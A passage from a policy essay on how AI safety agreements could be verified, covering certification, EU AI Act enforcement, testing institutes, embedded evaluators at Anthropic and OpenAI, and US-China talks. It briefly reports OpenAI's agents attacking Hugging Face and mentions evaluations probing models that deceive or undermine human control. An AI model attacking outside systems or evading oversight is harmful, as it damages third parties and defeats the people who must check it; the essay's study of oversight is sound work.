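The organisation could not punish anyone itself. Instead, certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to leave the cost of punishing a rule-breaker to others. But a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, so governments could avoid imposing the penalty only by acting together.

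The strength of the threat depends on which states join. Suppose weak rules are worth 10 a year to state B, and its foreign trade in AI is worth 40. If certified states account for a fifth of that trade, B loses only 8 by being excluded, so it stays out. If they account for half, it loses 20 and has good reason to join. States cannot threaten to withdraw access that a country has already lost, as Russian aviation showed. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs among the strains on relations in November 2026. The United States therefore has less left to withhold from China, the country whose compliance would worry it most.

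### What certification keeps secret and what it misses

Under certification, foreign auditors would see laws, staffing and enforcement records, while technical details would stay with the national regulator. Trager and colleagues still warn that states may try to use the organisation to gain access to the laboratories' technology. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, and an AI company could be expected to like the plan, though their employment does not count against the argument.

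Relying on a national regulator protects sensitive information only while foreign auditors examine the regulator's work superficially. To judge whether the regulator tested a dangerous model properly, the auditors would need to know which tests it ran and what the model did, and some of that is sensitive. If they review only laws and budgets, the result will probably resemble FATF's experience, where adequate laws were far more common than effective supervision.

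A regulator may also come to see things as the company does. AI companies can pay experts much more than a government can, and they know their own models better, so an AI regulator could easily show the same weaknesses that the American aviation regulator showed with Boeing. If a government regards an AI company as a national champion, vital to its economy or armed forces, it may order even a competent and honest regulator to let the company pass.

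The bargaining example shows why a rival would worry most about such orders. State A needed a detection probability of 0.71. If careless companies were the only danger, a regulator in B that caught 90 per cent of private companies' violations would be enough. But if B's government ordered the violation, the regulator would report nothing, and the organisation's audit would have to reach 0.71 by itself, using records prepared by the same government. Certification therefore suits an agreement in which each government wants to restrain its own companies, but is much less suited to one meant to stop governments racing each other.

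Trager and colleagues do not claim to solve that harder problem. Their plan excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence, where they expect slower progress. The exclusion protects the secrets governments value most, but it means a government could move a forbidden project into a military programme and stay certified.

### Regulators with legal powers

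The European Commission probably has the broadest powers over advanced AI of any Western regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Articles 91 and 92 it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts of its own choosing to do so, and ask for access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

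For the EU this is direct verification of American companies. As with a port inspection, the companies must submit to it if they want to sell in Europe. The Commission could also serve as an intermediary for other countries. Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets, but allows it to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Brazil, for example, could learn something about an American model without trusting an American regulator. But the Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it is much harder to apply to a model that a Californian laboratory keeps for its own use. The powers are also too new to have much of a record.

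In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice explaining how developers could comply, and most of the large American developers cooperated with it. Meta refused to sign and complained of legal uncertainty. OpenAI now uses a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both the code and California's law on frontier AI. Shared documents like this would make it easier for an international body to compare jurisdictions, but they contain only a company's own declarations about its procedures.

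California's law has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and may not punish employees who report grave dangers. The law does not require an outside audit. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would never show an evaluator it had invited, but only after something has gone wrong.

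Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers. California's AB 1405, in the form its Assembly approved in 2025, would require anyone conducting AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of auditors and accept complaints about them. The register could help a foreign government identify an auditor, but it would not include the auditor's findings.

An American state also cannot speak for the federal government, which would have to sign any treaty and runs the military programmes a rival would worry about. Congress could override state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill in which Anthropic proposed replacing significant parts of those laws with federal rules. He considers the draft stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others.

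China already has a national regulator. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI capable of influencing opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An international certifier could therefore examine China's regulator but would find no real equivalent in the United States. The US government would still be unlikely to accept assurances from the Cyberspace Administration, since the agency answers to the government whose conduct would be in question and much of its work is political censorship.

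### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Their governments fund them and choose their staff, but the institutes mostly depend on developers for early access to models. *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered the American institute early access to the company's next model, after a similar arrangement with Britain. Late in 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Allies can evidently accept each other's test results, at least when they do the testing together.

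The American institute has also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need China's permission, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone can run the models. This form of unilateral monitoring shows what a released model can do, but not how much computing went into it or what the company has not released.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Later that month President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and in practice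 the companies have chosen their own evaluators. Another state could rely on the accord only as far as it trusted both the companies and the evaluators they chose.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, received the closest access under the arrangements Anthropic announced in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions.

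According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic said it withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. Anthropic is more concerned about competitors than foreign armies, but it faces the same trade-off between transparency and security.

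Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company they examine, so this arrangement does not meet that criterion.

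OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details one set of terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for further access. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

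| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission or its experts | The Commission | Public funds | Documents, the model, source code | The Commission, and foreign regulators with confidentiality agreements |
| British and American institutes | Their governments | Public funds | Mostly what the developer offers | The government and developer, with some public reports |
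| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR took no fee for its study of research speed | Most internal systems, but not model architecture | The public, after limited redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR, details unsettled | Anthropic, which may have to approve publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and records | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board in full, the public in part |

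Under the agreement with Transluce, the complete findings go to a committee on the prover's side. Euratom, by contrast, had to send the IAEA its working papers for inspections the IAEA attended. The published terms of these pilots give foreign governments no similar right.

### What METR could find out and what it could tell

A METR study from November 2026 shows how much more an evaluator can learn than the public. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI was doing part of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It has other funding, and reported about $71 million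 in new commitments in August.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The report discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would make the risks worse.

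Access to private information changed what METR could report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

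METR's report gives other governments an answer but withholds the measurement, much like a warhead detector that shows only a green light. But two states would agree on a warhead test beforehand and could examine the machine. Here the evidence was open to several interpretations, and a government reading the published version could not work out for itself whether the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. It would have to trust the judgement of an American organisation that the American company had invited. If a treaty set a limit at a factor of two, even two governments acting honestly would argue over this evidence.

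Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish over time. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR later saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In another exercise, described in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, but each company could decide which non-public evidence was published. Anthropic's October terms replaced this kind of approval with a right to make redactions, which METR can challenge publicly.

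### How far OpenAI went

OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, are more restrictive than Anthropic's for METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. OpenAI may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the limits affected its conclusions.

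The evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This weakens one of the simplest ways to discover a violation, since an employee with something to report may not want the company to know. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

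METR's role at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of a particular kind, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this claim rests on OpenAI's own footnote. The fourth evaluator, the AI company Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a consultant than to a verifier.

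Time limits matter as much as rules about access. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, outside investigators had two days at OpenAI at first, and two more visits brought the total to six. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one investigator described as often wrong or overconfident. An intermediary is weaker if it depends on the inspected industry's own technology to read the evidence, a problem Euratom's inspectors never had.

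OpenAI presented the four agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the accord but argues they fall short of Altman's earlier, stronger promise, and Transluce's description of its own access supports his argument.

### Why companies asked for outside checks

Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators in when no American law required it. The invitations seem to count against the view that provers resist inspection, but the terms the companies negotiated fit it better. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it gives evaluators the information and lets them publish conclusions. The bargaining theory would predict that a prover would give this reason for preferring an intermediary.

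The companies' private demands were also stricter than their public promises. Reuters reported, in an article The Indian Express reprinted as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three weeks earlier, Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and the two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work. The article relies on anonymous sources. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

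American negotiators had similarly demanded inspections "anywhere, anytime" in 1987, but retreated once they considered the effects at home. Anthropic instead moved toward its promise, and by mid-October had given METR terms fairly close to it. It may have decided that an evaluator with obvious restrictions would convince nobody, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has good commercial reasons to want to be believed.

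In May 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders went further than either company has gone since. They wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Here a prover was proposing direct verification by an international body. OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing it at the time, because no such body existed. The November terms are better evidence of the access OpenAI will now accept, because they apply to real people in its offices.

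However, neither company's conduct shows what a government would accept. A company worries about competitors and can gain customers and investors by being open. A government must also consider its armed forces and intelligence agencies. No government is known to have offered a rival's inspectors access to its AI laboratories. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them.

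An agreement could use the same kind of evaluators on different terms. The two governments could each approve the team, pay it from a common fund, and have it send its full findings to a small group of officials from both sides. This would remove the company's control over who checks it, but also bring back much of the leakage that companies and governments want an intermediary to prevent.

### Talks between the United States and China

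The talks between Washington and Beijing have not produced any public arrangement for verification. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

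The channel could itself create a need for verification. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power network by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that it is unclear how either government would do this. A telephone call can deliver an explanation quickly, but the other side would need the company's logs or a report from somebody it trusted to know whether the explanation was true.

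Before the US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would help each side judge the work of the other's testers, which any certification system would require, but it would not let either side check a particular model. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The article is a weak source for such an important claim, and without an agreed way to check compliance, any guardrails would depend on each government's word.

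Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
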